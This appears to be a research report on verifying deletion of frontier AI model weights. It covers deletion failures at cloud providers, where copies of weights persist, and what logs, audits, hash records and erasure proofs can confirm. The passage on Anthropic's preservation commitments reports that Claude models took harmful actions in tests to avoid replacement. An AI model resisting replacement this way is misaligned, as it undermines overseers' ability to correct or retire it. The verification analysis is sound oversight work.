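Published deadlines describe what should happen when deletion works. In three incidents since 2017, data that Dropbox, AWS or Google had apparently removed still existed, and in a fourth, an alert from Apple led AWS to change how it deletes data. Facebook's engineers have also counted the errors in their company's deletion rules, and their study is the closest there is to systematic evidence.

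### Dropbox: files that came back after years

In early 2017, users of the file-syncing service Dropbox found deleted folders reappearing in their accounts. One user, alex b.35, wrote in the Dropbox forum post *deleted folder re appeared after a couple of years* that a folder had returned with its files intact about two years after its deletion. iTnews' *Dropbox 'inadvertently' kept users' deleted files for up to 7 years* describes similar complaints about files deleted two to seven years earlier, and CIO Dive mentions folders deleted as far back as 2009.

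Dropbox normally removed deleted files from its servers within 60 days. An employee explained in a forum post that some deleted files had inconsistent metadata (the records that describe a file), so the company had "quarantined" them, excluding them from permanent deletion until someone could repair the records. When engineers made the repair, they accidentally restored the files to their owners' accounts. The employee called this Dropbox's own mistake and said that nobody had access to the files in the meantime.

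Dropbox quarantined the files deliberately, which was probably sensible for a company that fears losing data, because acting on a file's incorrect records could delete something else. But the files' owners could not see the quarantine, and they would probably never have heard of it if the repair had worked as planned. Dropbox was slow to explain even after the files came back. One user waited about a week for a reply from the support team, which said it could not give details during the investigation. According to CIO Dive, the company did not comment on why the fault had lasted so long.

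Dropbox then removed the restored files again, except those their owners had since moved or edited. Fortune's *Dropbox Didn’t Actually Delete Your ‘Deleted’ Files* (2017) also reports this exception. For 30 days, users could ask the support team to restore the files, though they could not do so themselves. Dropbox therefore still had recoverable copies after the second deletion.

A quarantined weight file would be just as hard to notice. A forgotten terabyte costs about $20 a month at the rate used earlier for soft-deleted data ($0.02 per gigabyte per month), which is too little for anyone at a large provider to spot in the accounts.

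### AWS and Apple: a changed deletion process

In June 2024, Business Insider reported on an internal AWS document about Apple, a large customer code-named "Fruitstand". According to Sharma's (2024) summary of the report, Apple had pointed out a cloud security issue, and AWS responded by significantly changing its data-deletion process.

All of these accounts were past the 90-day period for reopening a closed account. AWS deletes the contents after that period but sets no deadline for finishing, so it may not have broken any written promise by leaving data behind. Apple had to ask AWS to search for the data, because a customer loses access to an account on closing it. A smaller customer might not have got such a thorough search.

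A changed process does not by itself show what data had survived or for how long. For model weights, a complete leftover file would matter far more than a record that the file once existed.

### Google Nest: video that should have expired

Nancy Guthrie disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on the night of 31 January 2026. Her front door had a Google Nest camera, but she had no paid subscription. Google should have deleted the video within three to six hours under the free plan, according to CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*.

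The county sheriff, Chris Nanos, said that the camera had gone offline shortly before 2 a.m. and that its software had later detected movement, but that there was no video. According to WBHM's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage*, he said the data had been overwritten because there was no subscription. Nanos attributed this to his analysts, who he said had not finished.

On 10 February, the FBI released video of a masked person at the door and said investigators had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems". Tom's Guide dates the recovery to 9 February, eight days after the recording. In *How Google played a key role in recovering the video*, Gold and Stelter cite a person familiar with the investigation, who said that Google's engineers took several days to recover the video and that investigators had not known whether the work would succeed.

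Little else is certain. Google told CBS News only that it was assisting the investigation. Riddle and Liedtke (2026), in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected*, add that the company did not immediately answer questions about how an apparently disconnected camera had captured the video, or how anyone had extracted it. Several experts offered explanations, but none of them claimed to have seen Google's systems:

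- Alex Stamos, a security expert, suggested to CBS News that Google marks a non-subscriber's video for deletion but may not delete the file for days, and overwrites the data only when it needs the space.
- Patrick Jackson, a former data researcher at the National Security Agency, suggested that a tamper alert from the camera might prompt Google to keep the video for longer.
- Jim Jones, who directs a digital forensics program at George Mason University, told NPR, the US public radio network whose report WBHM published, that a camera without power sends no new recordings, so it cannot cause the old ones to be overwritten. He also thought that Google might move non-subscribers' video to a separate storage area.

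Stamos's explanation needs the fewest assumptions, because Google Cloud describes much the same process for its customers' data. Deleted data can stay on its active systems for about two months. Eight days would be normal on that schedule, but Google has not said that it applies to Nest. If Jackson is right, Google kept the video on purpose, and the case is not an example of slow deletion.

Later that month, investigators asked Google whether it could recover more footage. Nanos paraphrased the answer as "We don’t think we can get anything, but we’ll try" (Phillips 2026, *Sheriff*). He compared the work to peeling layers of paint, with images lying over other images. Jones says overwritten data is gone for good, so the comparison is misleading if it suggests that engineers can read it.

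Google also probably did not break a promise. Guthrie had not asked it to delete the video, and the limit of a few hours may only have applied to how long a free user could watch it. Her case shows that a provider may still have data that the customer can no longer see.

### AWS in 2025: an account that support staff said was gone

In 2025, AWS support told Abdelkader Boudih, a software engineer, that it had terminated the data in his account, which held ten years of work. Windows Central's *AWS Data Crisis* points out that AWS's documentation allows 90 days between closing an account and deleting its data, and that Boudih got fewer than 20. AWS blamed a problem with a third party who had been paying the bills. Boudih replied that AWS could have charged another card on file or suspended the service without deleting anything.

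AWS later restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* reports that Boudih credited "one human being inside AWS", after the company's representatives had insisted for days that the data could not be recovered. The same employee gave an account of what had happened inside AWS, which outsiders cannot easily check, but the restoration is remarkable whatever the reason.

The restoration is not enough to identify which kind of copy survived. AWS may never have begun the deletion, or it may have deleted the live data and then recovered it from a backup. The word "terminated" is also inconclusive, because AWS uses it for permanently shutting down a rented server, which can leave disks and snapshots in place.

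Support staff presumably rely on an account's recorded status and do not examine the storage. They may have believed what they told Boudih, just as Nanos's analysts may have believed that the Nest video had been overwritten. In both cases, someone with more access looked again and found the data. A support agent's statement that a model's weights are gone would therefore be weak evidence, even if the agent had no reason to lie.

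### What Facebook found when it looked

The four incidents became public by chance, but Facebook's engineers searched for errors. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that carries out deletions for Facebook, Instagram and the company's dating service, and checks whether programmers have correctly specified what to delete.

Deleting a user's data from a social network is harder than deleting a file. Facebook stores each user, photo or comment as an "object" and records the links between them, such as which user created a photo. For each kind of link, a programmer has to decide whether deleting the first object should also delete the second, or only the link. If the programmer forgets or chooses wrongly, some data can remain after a user has deleted everything.

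The engineers measured these errors in several ways.

| What they examined | Period | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of link that Instagram programmers created before the system required a deletion rule | April to July 2019 | 56 of 70 had no rule |
| Rules that programmers wrote when the system required one, reviewed by a privacy expert | 24 to 27 June 2019 | 8 of 334 were wrong |
| Stored data, scanned for links to objects that no longer existed | May 2018 to April 2019 | 3,266 missing rules |
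| Rules that the software suspected of keeping too much | January 2020 | 66 of 91 were wrong |

Programmers forgot deletion 80% of the time when they weren't required to write a deletion rule, and made a mistake in about 2.4% of cases when they were. Facebook was adding new kinds of link so quickly that even the lower rate meant about two wrong rules a day. Not all of these left data behind, as the engineers estimated that mistakes that deleted too much were about twice as common as mistakes that kept too much.

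Many of the missing rules had a similar history. In 2013, programmers created a link that recorded which pages a user had recently viewed, and they wrote code to delete it along with the user's account. Others later reused the link for a different type of account, for people who manage pages, but nobody updated the deletion code. When these people deleted their accounts, the lists of pages they had viewed remained until the system flagged the problem in May 2018. The same kind of mistake would have kept all the private messages of people who deleted their dating accounts, but engineers found it before the dating service launched. A deletion script for model weights could miss copies in the same way if the developer's staff began saving weights somewhere new and nobody updated the script.

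A deletion can stall even when its rules are correct. Facebook's policy allows 90 days for a deletion and up to another 90 for backups, the same 180-day total that Google and CoreWeave set. One user's account deletion made no progress for 45 days, first because of a fault in old code and then because of a change in how a database's delete command worked. Engineers had to fix both before the deletion could finish. About 14% of deletions needed more than one attempt, and Cohn-Gordon and colleagues think up to that share might never have finished without a system that kept retrying.

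About 12 billion deletions finished on 31 July 2019, nearly all of them within 90 days. The paper gives the share as 99.99999% in its text and slightly more in a chart, so between about 240 and 1,200 took longer. The sample contains only deletions that finished, so it would leave out any that were stuck forever.

The system also copies each item it deletes to a "restoration log", so that engineers can undo mistakes. They used these logs in 21 incidents between February and December 2019. In one, a faulty clean-up deleted about 100 million records of users' devices, and two engineers restored them in 12 hours. The databases that hold the logs have their own backups, which could outlast the 90-day limit. Facebook therefore uses cryptographic erasure routinely. It encrypts the log entries with a new key each day and keeps each key only in memory, for 90 days.

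The study is a limited guide to other companies. Its authors all worked at Facebook, and they assumed that programmers make honest mistakes but do not act maliciously. They counted faulty rules rather than the data that survived because of them, and a single missing rule could have affected millions of people or nobody. The counts are also incomplete. In a test on 4,000 kinds of link, the software's checks recognised only about 61% of those that should have triggered a further deletion. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues report that Facebook fixed every error they identified and deleted the data that remained.

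### Causes, and why there is no failure rate

The five cases have different causes, and some of the causes are much better established than others.

| Cause | Case | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Software error | Dropbox | Public explanation by Dropbox's staff |
| Deletion rules that missed some data | Facebook | Inspection by Facebook's engineers |
| Unspecified fault in the deletion process | AWS and Apple | Press report that AWS changed the process after Apple's alert |
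| Data that the service was not expected to keep | Google Nest | The FBI's statement that the data existed; the reason is unconfirmed |
| Wrong statement that data was gone | AWS and Boudih; the sheriff in the Nest case | Later recovery of the data |

Errors like those at Facebook are most likely where data is spread over many linked records. A finished model may be a single file, and a developer that stores it in one place needs few deletion rules, so there are few it could forget. The model's checkpoints are more like Facebook's data, because a training run can produce hundreds of them under different names and in different systems.

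The figures needed to calculate a failure rate do not exist, and these incidents came to light by chance. Dropbox's users learned of the quarantine only because the repair went wrong, Apple's alert reached the press through an internal AWS document, the FBI was investigating an abduction, and Boudih found a sympathetic employee. Many similar failures may remain undiscovered, and a great many deletions certainly worked without making the news. Without knowing both numbers, nobody can say whether one deletion in a thousand fails or one in a billion. Facebook's figures come closest, but they are rates of error in writing rules at one company in 2019 and 2020.

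None of the cases involves model weights or an owner who secretly wanted to keep the data. The people who deleted files from Dropbox wanted them gone, and Boudih openly wanted the data back. The cases are therefore evidence that data can survive by accident. A developer that deletes its weights in good faith could be wrong about whether they are gone, and so could the provider that confirms the deletion.

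## Copies of model weights outside the main storage account

Even if a developer completely deletes a frontier model's weights from its main storage account, copies usually remain in many other places. These include the drives of training machines, research clusters, the servers that answer users' requests, and the data centres of other companies that sell access to the model.

### Checkpoints made during training

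During training, the weights are in the memory of thousands of chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the training software splits it across many. The software usually also trains several copies of the whole model in parallel, each on different batches of data. With so many machines, something breaks every few hours. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, which used 16,000 chips and had 419 failures in 54 days. Developers save checkpoints so that they lose minutes of work instead of weeks when something fails.

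A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual arithmetic. The chips calculate with weights of 2 bytes each. To update them accurately, the training software also keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that guide the next update, which together take another 12 bytes. At 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of the one-terabyte model, which has 500 billion weights, takes up 7 TB.

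Other sources give similar figures. Vaske (2026), in *Enabling AI Storage Benchmark Evolution*, puts the optimizer state, the extra data needed to resume training, at 6 to 12 bytes per weight. For a model with 500 billion weights, that would add 3 to 6 TB to the weights themselves. MLCommons assumes a 15 TB checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights, while OpenSFS (2026) lists 18 TB for the same benchmark. For a model half that size, the checkpoint would be 7.5 or 9 TB.

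A full checkpoint of this kind contains the weights twice, once in the 2-byte form and once in the more precise form. If the developer deleted everything else in it, training could not resume exactly where it stopped, but the weights would still be a working model.

Han and colleagues designed a system that saves training data in three places:

1. Each machine frequently records the latest changes to the model, in compressed form, in its own memory.
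2. It copies these records to the memory of a neighbouring machine in the same rack, in case it breaks down.
3. Less often, the system writes a full checkpoint to remote storage such as S3, in case the whole rack fails.

Memory is scarce, so the system deletes old records from it, but only after the full checkpoint that replaces them has been saved to remote storage. Han and colleagues tested this on models of up to 40 billion weights, and frontier developers may do it differently. But any system meant to survive failures needs a recoverable copy at all times, so it won't delete the old copy until a new one has been saved.

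The copies in memory disappear when the machines lose power, but copies on the training machines' own drives remain. MLCommons has a test for developers who save checkpoints to such drives first because they are faster to reach than remote storage. These drives typically use flash memory, which can retain old data even after the software has overwritten it.

MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 16,000 chips should save a checkpoint about every nine minutes, or 155 times a day. A 54-day run would then produce 8,370 checkpoints, which would fill about 59 PB at 7 TB each. No developer would want to keep them all. Each developer decides how many to keep, and outsiders rarely know the number. *Beyond Throughput* (Zheng, 2025) allows 1 PB for 1,000 checkpoints at Argonne, a US supercomputing centre whose needs may be quite different from a frontier developer's.

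While training continues, all this writing probably overwrites deleted checkpoints fairly quickly. The writing stops when the run ends, so traces of the last checkpoints, which are also the most capable, could survive longest unless another run soon starts on the same drives.

### Working copies, servers and caches

After training, several teams need the weights at once. Some test the model for dangerous abilities, while others fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or improve it at a particular task. These teams often work on separate clusters under separate accounts, and they copy the weights there because repeatedly reading a terabyte from a distant data centre would be slow. They have little reason to delete the copies when the work is finished.

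The servers that answer users' requests hold far more copies. A server has to load the weights into its chips' memory before it can run the model, so each running copy of the one-terabyte model occupies a group of about 16 chips. A popular model runs on many such groups, each with a complete copy.

Loading a terabyte of model weights over a network connection of 100 gigabits per second takes at least 80 seconds, and much longer if dozens of groups of servers request them at once after a power cut. Operators can avoid the wait by keeping a cache, a local copy of the weights on drives inside or near the servers. A restarted server then reads from the cache instead of main storage, so it could restart even after the developer had deleted the original file.

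Deleting the original weights file doesn't stop a running server, because the weights are already in its memory. If an operator later switches the server to another model, the old model's file may stay in the cache until the software needs the space.

### Other companies' clouds

Developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft used to be exclusive. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised it to allow distribution through other providers, and that a month later GPT-5.5 was generally available on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. GPT-6 Astra reached general availability there on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Microsoft offers the same model through its own service, Foundry,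 according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists six ways to reach Claude models, through Anthropic's own service and the clouds of AWS, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic operates four of them. Amazon and Google operate one each and set their own dates for retiring a model. AWS and Google Cloud also each offer Claude through a service that Anthropic operates, so a model could disappear from one service on AWS while customers kept using it through the other.

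The operator of such a service needs the weights to run it. Amazon and Google presumably keep them in their own accounts, where a delete command from the developer has no effect. The developer would have to ask each partner to delete its copies and then rely on its confirmation.

The number of regions where a model is sold is a poor guide to how many copies of its weights exist. AWS sells GPT-5.6 in more than 25 regions, but the weights don't have to be in all of them, because AWS can send a customer's request to chips in another region (Dickens, *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*). For GPT-6 Astra, AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists one access point that is available only in Oregon and another that routes requests across the United States or worldwide. Two of the regions that AWS keeps separate for the US government also offer smaller GPT-5.6 models,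 according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Only AWS could give an inspector a reliable list of the sites that hold the weights.

### A copy on a classified network

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* explains that OpenAI had planned the project with Microsoft. An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, delivered the weights in locked metal briefcases in May 2025, according to a news article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The article is apparently Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

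No command in a commercial storage account could delete that copy. A foreign inspector would also be unlikely to be allowed to examine a nuclear weapons laboratory's classified machines. Barnett expects a similar problem with AI chips in military data centres, because states may refuse to include those chips in any tracking scheme. If a government holds a copy of a frontier model, the model would still exist in the same country even if the developer deleted every copy it controls.

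### An inventory for a one-terabyte model

The following example gives a rough idea of the numbers. It assumes that:

- the finished weights take up 1 TB and a full checkpoint 7 TB;
- the developer keeps 100 full checkpoints in its main account, and the last one is also still on the training machines' drives;
- research teams have 10 working copies in other accounts, along with 10 fine-tuned versions of 1 TB each and two reduced-precision versions of 500 GB and 250 GB;
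- the model runs at 20 sites, of which the developer operates eight and three cloud partners operate four each;
- every site stores one copy of the file and runs 50 groups of servers, each with one copy in its chips' memory and another in a cache;
- a government laboratory has one copy offline.

The checkpoint size follows from Han and colleagues' arithmetic, and the figure of three partners is based on the number of outside clouds that offer Claude. The other figures are guesses, since developers don't publish them. A thousand groups of 16 chips would be 16,000 chips, which is plausible for a widely used model.

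| Where the copies are | Copies | Terabytes | Would a delete command in the main account reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights in the main account | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Checkpoints in the main account | 100 | 700 | Yes, if it covers every checkpoint |
| Last checkpoint on the training machines' drives | 1 | 7 | No |
| Research teams' working copies | 10 | 10 | No |
| Fine-tuned and reduced-precision versions | 12 | 10.75 | No |
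| Stored files at the developer's serving sites | 8 | 8 | No |
| Stored files at the partners' serving sites | 12 | 12 | No |
| Caches at all serving sites | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Chip memory at all serving sites | 1,000 | 1,000 | No, but the copies disappear when the power is off |
| Offline copy at a government laboratory | 1 | 1 | No |
| **Total** | **2,145** | **2,749.75** | **101 copies, 701 TB** |

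At best, the command deletes fewer than 5% of the copies, although those copies make up about a quarter of the data because checkpoints are so large. Deleting only the file of finished weights removes one copy out of 2,145. The table counts each stored file once, leaves out the provider's replicas and backups, and assumes that no snapshot or retention lock preserves the files in the main account.

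The 2,000 copies on servers are perhaps less of a problem than they seem, because their operators know where the machines are, can switch them off and wipe the caches, and will soon want the space for another model. Another 44 copies, with about 49 TB of data, are outside both these servers and the main account. They are harder to deal with because they belong to several research teams, three outside companies and a government, and no single administrator can list them all. Keeping 10 checkpoints instead of 100 would cut the overall total to about 2,120 TB, but the 44 copies would remain.

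A checkpoint from early in training may be too weak to be worth hiding, but one from the last few days may be nearly as good as the finished model. The late checkpoint's optimizer state would also let someone complete the training at a small fraction of the original cost. An agreement that named only the finished weights would not cover such a checkpoint.

The table also leaves out stolen copies. Barnett warns that someone may have taken the weights before any monitoring began. If a developer has shared weights with a small group, authorities might still stop them from spreading, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had copied them further. No total can be calculated for open weights, because cloud providers can't delete copies that people have downloaded.

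Developers could keep the inventory shorter from the start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use. They suggest securing a data centre well enough to prevent the weights from leaving, and monitoring it closely. An inspector would then examine one or two buildings instead of 20 sites and an unknown number of research accounts. But the developer would have to set this up before sending the weights anywhere else, and would lose much of the convenience of selling the model through several clouds.

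### Altered copies

The simplest way to search for a file is by its hash, a short value that a program calculates from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single bit produces a completely different one. A hash search can find exact copies of the original weights, but it misses altered versions, even those that are just as useful.

Developers produce such versions all the time. Fine-tuning changes many of the weights slightly, usually without removing the model's general abilities. Reducing the precision stores each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. At one byte per weight the example model shrinks to 500 GB, and at half a byte to 250 GB. The smaller versions lose some accuracy but often perform close to the original. The 250 GB version is easier to hide, and it is easier to run because it would fit in the memory of four 80 GB chips.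 Brown, Rivera and colleagues argue in *Aggressive compression enables LLM weight theft* (2026), which Barnett cites, that compression makes it easier to steal a model.

Even unaltered weights may not match the original hash. In training, each chip saves its own part of the model, so a checkpoint consists of many files. In MLCommons's trillion-weight example, 1,024 processes each write at least one file. Together these files contain the whole model, but none has the same hash as the single file of finished weights.

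An honest developer can also overlook altered copies. If it agrees to delete a model and removes every file with that model's name, it can miss a version that a team fine-tuned for medical questions, which may have a different name, a different owner within the company and its own customers. The developer would have to delete that version only if the agreement covers derived versions, as the FTC's Cambridge Analytica order did. The agreement would also have to specify when a derived version no longer counts as the same model, since a model can go through so much further training that it has little in common with the one it started from.

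Some altered versions are easier to deal with because the fine-tuning method leaves the original weights intact and saves only a small file of changes. This file is useless without the original weights, so deleting every copy of those weights disables every version that depends on them.

### Why developers keep old weights

Developers also keep old models on purpose. They may want to return to an earlier model if a new one turns out badly, or to compare the two in research. Archive storage is so cheap that deleting an old model would save almost no money.

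In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. From then on, the promise also covered models in significant internal use. Anthropic explained that some users prefer a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and that researchers can still learn from old models. It also cited the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced, though it called this the most speculative reason.

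Its remaining reason was safety. In some tests, Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to do this if retirement is less final. By this argument, deletion carries its own safety risk, which the parties to an agreement to remove dangerous models would have to weigh against the danger of keeping them. The evidence comes from fictional scenarios, so it is hard to know how large that risk would be in practice.

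In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi noted the objection that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would end with the company, and suggested that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take them over. Anthropic has since changed the commitment. As of late November 2026, its constitution, which describes how its models should behave, makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

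Because of the exception, Anthropic could now obey a deletion order under an international agreement without breaking its promise. Treaties bind states, however, so a government would probably have to turn the agreement into domestic law before the company itself was legally bound. The other change could make deletion harder to confirm, because a trustee or another organisation may one day hold weights that are meant to outlast the company. An inspector would have to ask whether Anthropic had already made such an arrangement.

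An inspector cannot conclude from a model's "retired" status that its weights are gone, or even that servers have stopped running it. Anthropic calls a model "retired" when requests to it fail on the platforms that the company operates. By early December 2026 it had listed 20 model versions as retired, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and under its commitment the weights of all of them should still exist. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of the company's chat service can still talk to the model and that others can request access.

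## What logs, audits and erasure proofs can confirm

A retired model and a deleted one look the same to anyone outside the company, because requests to both fail. To tell them apart, an inspector needs evidence from the storage systems, the drives or the people who run them. "We have deleted the model" can mean that the delete command ran, that every copy held by the provider is gone, or that no copy exists anywhere. The table shows which of these each kind of evidence can confirm.

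| Evidence | What it can support | Whom or what the inspector must trust | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a delete request, or a deletion log | The command ran | Whoever keeps the log | Other versions, accounts and backups |
| Provider's certificate | The command ran; the provider's copies are gone, if the certificate covers backups | The provider and its records | Copies held by anyone else |
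| SOC 2 audit | The provider usually follows its deletion procedures | The auditor, and the records the provider supplies | Any particular file |
| Storage inventory or hash search | No matching file in the places searched | Whoever produces the list | Unlisted places and altered copies |
| On-site inspection | Certain drives or tapes no longer hold data | The inspector's own staff and equipment | Drives and tapes that nobody presented |
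| Proof of secure erasure | One device is full of new data | The device's stated capacity and its isolation | Every other device |
| Hashes recorded since training began | The deleted file was the model; which checkpoints existed | The outside body that holds the record | The number of copies |

No row reaches the claim that no copy exists anywhere.

### Responses and logs

S3 returns the same success code whether it destroys a file or only hides it, and bulk deletion adds another ambiguity. CoreWeave's guide to deleting unused files, *Delete cold objects*, explains that one request can delete up to 1,000 files and returns a success code even if some of the deletions fail. The failures appear only in a list of errors inside the response. If 1,024 processes each write one file per checkpoint, 100 checkpoints contain 102,400 files. Deleting them takes 103 requests, all of which could return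 success codes while some of the files remained.

The guide also tells customers to turn versioning on before they delete, and suggests waiting about 30 days before removing the old versions. The log would then show a successful deletion about a month before the data left the account. CoreWeave advises customers who need auditable proof of deletion timing to use a different method.

An inspector should therefore ask for the full responses, the exact version IDs, and a listing of all versions, taken after the last request. If the developer could edit the log, it is no more reliable than the developer's own statement. The log is much better evidence that the command ran if the provider writes it and promptly sends it to someone outside both companies.

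### Certificates

Erasure certificates usually cover drives. Tom's Hardware's *The NVMe Destroyinator can wipe 16 NVMe drives simultaneously* describes a machine whose maker, 45Drives, promises a tamper-proof certificate for every drive it wipes. Blackbelt360, which sells erasure software, ties each certificate to a drive's serial number and automatically checks a sample of the wiped drives.

An erasure certificate can show that software wiped a certain drive and that nobody has altered the record of the wipe since, but not that the drive ever held the weights. To confirm that, the inspector needs the provider's records of where it put the file. In a large cloud, those records may list thousands of shared drives.

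A more useful certificate for a deleted cloud file would be a signed statement from the provider giving the date the last backup containing the file expired. The statement would be only as accurate as the provider's records, and AWS's support staff were wrong about Boudih's account. But the provider would have a reason to check before signing, since a false statement could have legal consequences.

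### What a SOC 2 auditor samples

Large providers publish or share SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every report must cover the security criteria, but the confidentiality criteria, which include disposing of confidential information, are optional, so an inspector should first check whether the report covers them.

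To test a control such as "staff wipe each retired drive", an auditor picks a sample from the provider's list of retired drives and looks for a record that staff followed the procedure for each one.

Suppose an auditor picks 25 deletion records at random out of 10,000. If 1% of the deletions failed, the chance that the sample includes at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. The chance that it includes the one deletion the inspector cares about is 0.25%. Even if it does, the auditor would normally check the record of the deletion, not the contents of the drives.

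A clean SOC 2 report is evidence that a provider generally deletes data competently. An inspector interested in one model would do better to have an auditor trace that model's files through the provider's systems, including the backups.

### Inventories and searches by hash

An inventory report lists the files in a bucket. CoreWeave's reports can include each file's name, version, size and last-read date, and can show which entries are delete markers. The provider's software produces the list, so the developer cannot simply leave a file out, but the developer does choose which buckets and columns the report covers. Reports are generated on a schedule and appear with some delay, so an inspector needs one that CoreWeave generated after the deletion.

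The last-read date may be the most interesting column. If the whole weight file was read the night before its deletion, the inspector should ask why. Someone could have copied it, but a server could also have loaded it while restarting.

The provider can use a hash of the weights to search its systems for identical files without showing the inspector anyone's data. A match is very strong evidence that a copy exists, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that the weights are gone, because the search misses altered or encrypted copies. Hash searches are therefore good at finding copies that an honest developer has forgotten, such as an exact duplicate in a research team's account.

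### Inspecting drives and tapes on site

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Their example is AI chips, which inspectors could start counting now and monitor with cameras to check that they stay in place. The same approach works for storage. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers of drives and tapes with purchase, repair and disposal records, and watch staff wipe or shred the media.

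Destroying a drive in front of the inspector is the best available evidence that the data on that drive is gone, because it doesn't depend on software. Reading the drive to check that it is empty does depend on software, because the drive's own chips control what it returns. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that states treat every chip they did not make as untrusted, even after inspecting it. Researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The proposal is about monitoring AI workloads, but a drive's controller raises the same problem.

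The developer also has reason to distrust the inspector. An inspector with access to a drive full of weights could steal them, and the inspection would then create the kind of copy it was supposed to rule out. Cankaya assumes that either side may cheat, and proposes keeping confidential data inside the building and letting only hashes and agreed results leave.

Routine access records could make site inspections more useful. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking cryptographic statements from a data centre's components with tamper-evident cameras and entry logs, and showing these to third parties. An inspector could then check whether a drive left the building last year, as well as which drives are there today.

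### Records kept since the start of training

A developer can collect evidence long before it deletes anything. Each time it saves a checkpoint, it can send the file's hash to an outside body. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, and with a good hash function nobody can later produce a different file that matches it. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Cankaya lists a similar rule that rival states might adopt, which would have developers submit hashes of all checkpoints, and of the training data used between them, to at least one independent body.

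Such a record helps because ordinary deletion logs identify a file only by name. On the day of the deletion, the inspector can have the file's hash recomputed and compare it with the one received during training. The inspector could also have a short stretch of training between two checkpoints repeated on trusted machines, to check that the original entry was for real weights rather than random data. The record then serves as a list of checkpoints, each of which the developer has to account for.

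An outside party needs to hold the logs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check that a model has forgotten particular data, describes a method that relies on the owner's training logs. The method is vulnerable because the owner has full access to the logs and can alter the recorded steps without retraining the model.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tests a system that logs the order of the data, the random seeds and the other settings for every small batch during training. Using this log, the data and an earlier checkpoint, Abdullah X repeated the training of a model with 2.8 billion weights and got a bit-for-bit identical result. The system can do this only for models whose training was logged this way, because nobody can create such a detailed record afterwards.

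A developer that deletes its finished weights but keeps the log, the data and an earlier checkpoint may therefore be able to rebuild the same file by repeating the training after that checkpoint. The tests used a single GPU, and exact repetition would be harder on the thousands of chips used to train a frontier model. A plain list of hashes is safer, because nobody can rebuild the weights from it.

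A list of hashes also doesn't show how many copies of each file exist, because identical copies have the same hash and can share one entry. Monitoring the network would help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all data sent into or out of an AI cluster. If the record began at the start of training, an inspector could ask the developer to explain any transfer large enough to contain the model. The proposal explicitly excludes undeclared computers, and guards would still have to watch for people carrying drives out of the building.

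### How a proof of secure erasure works

All the evidence described so far depends on somebody's records or on watching a drive being destroyed. A proof of secure erasure instead requires a device to show that it has no room left for the old data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might contain malicious software. The method fills the device's memory so completely that no such software can remain, rather than trying to detect it.

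For a drive with a capacity of 1 TB, the basic version works as follows:

1. The inspector isolates the drive and the computer controlling it, so that they can communicate only with the inspector's machine.
2. The inspector's machine generates 1 TB of random data and sends it to the drive, which stores it.
3. After the last byte has arrived, the inspector asks for all of it back.
4. The inspector compares the returned data with the original. If every bit matches, the drive has no space left for the old contents.

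The data must be random so that the drive can't compress it. If the drive kept just 16 bytes (128 bits) of its old contents, it would have to leave out 128 random bits and guess them in step 3, with a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, which is effectively zero. The drive must also receive all the data before returning any of it. Otherwise it could return each part as it arrived and never store the whole terabyte.

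The proof holds only if the inspector knows the device's true capacity, nobody has modified the hardware, and the device gets no outside help. The small program that receives and returns the data must also stay on the device, so Perito and Tsudik put it in memory that software cannot change.

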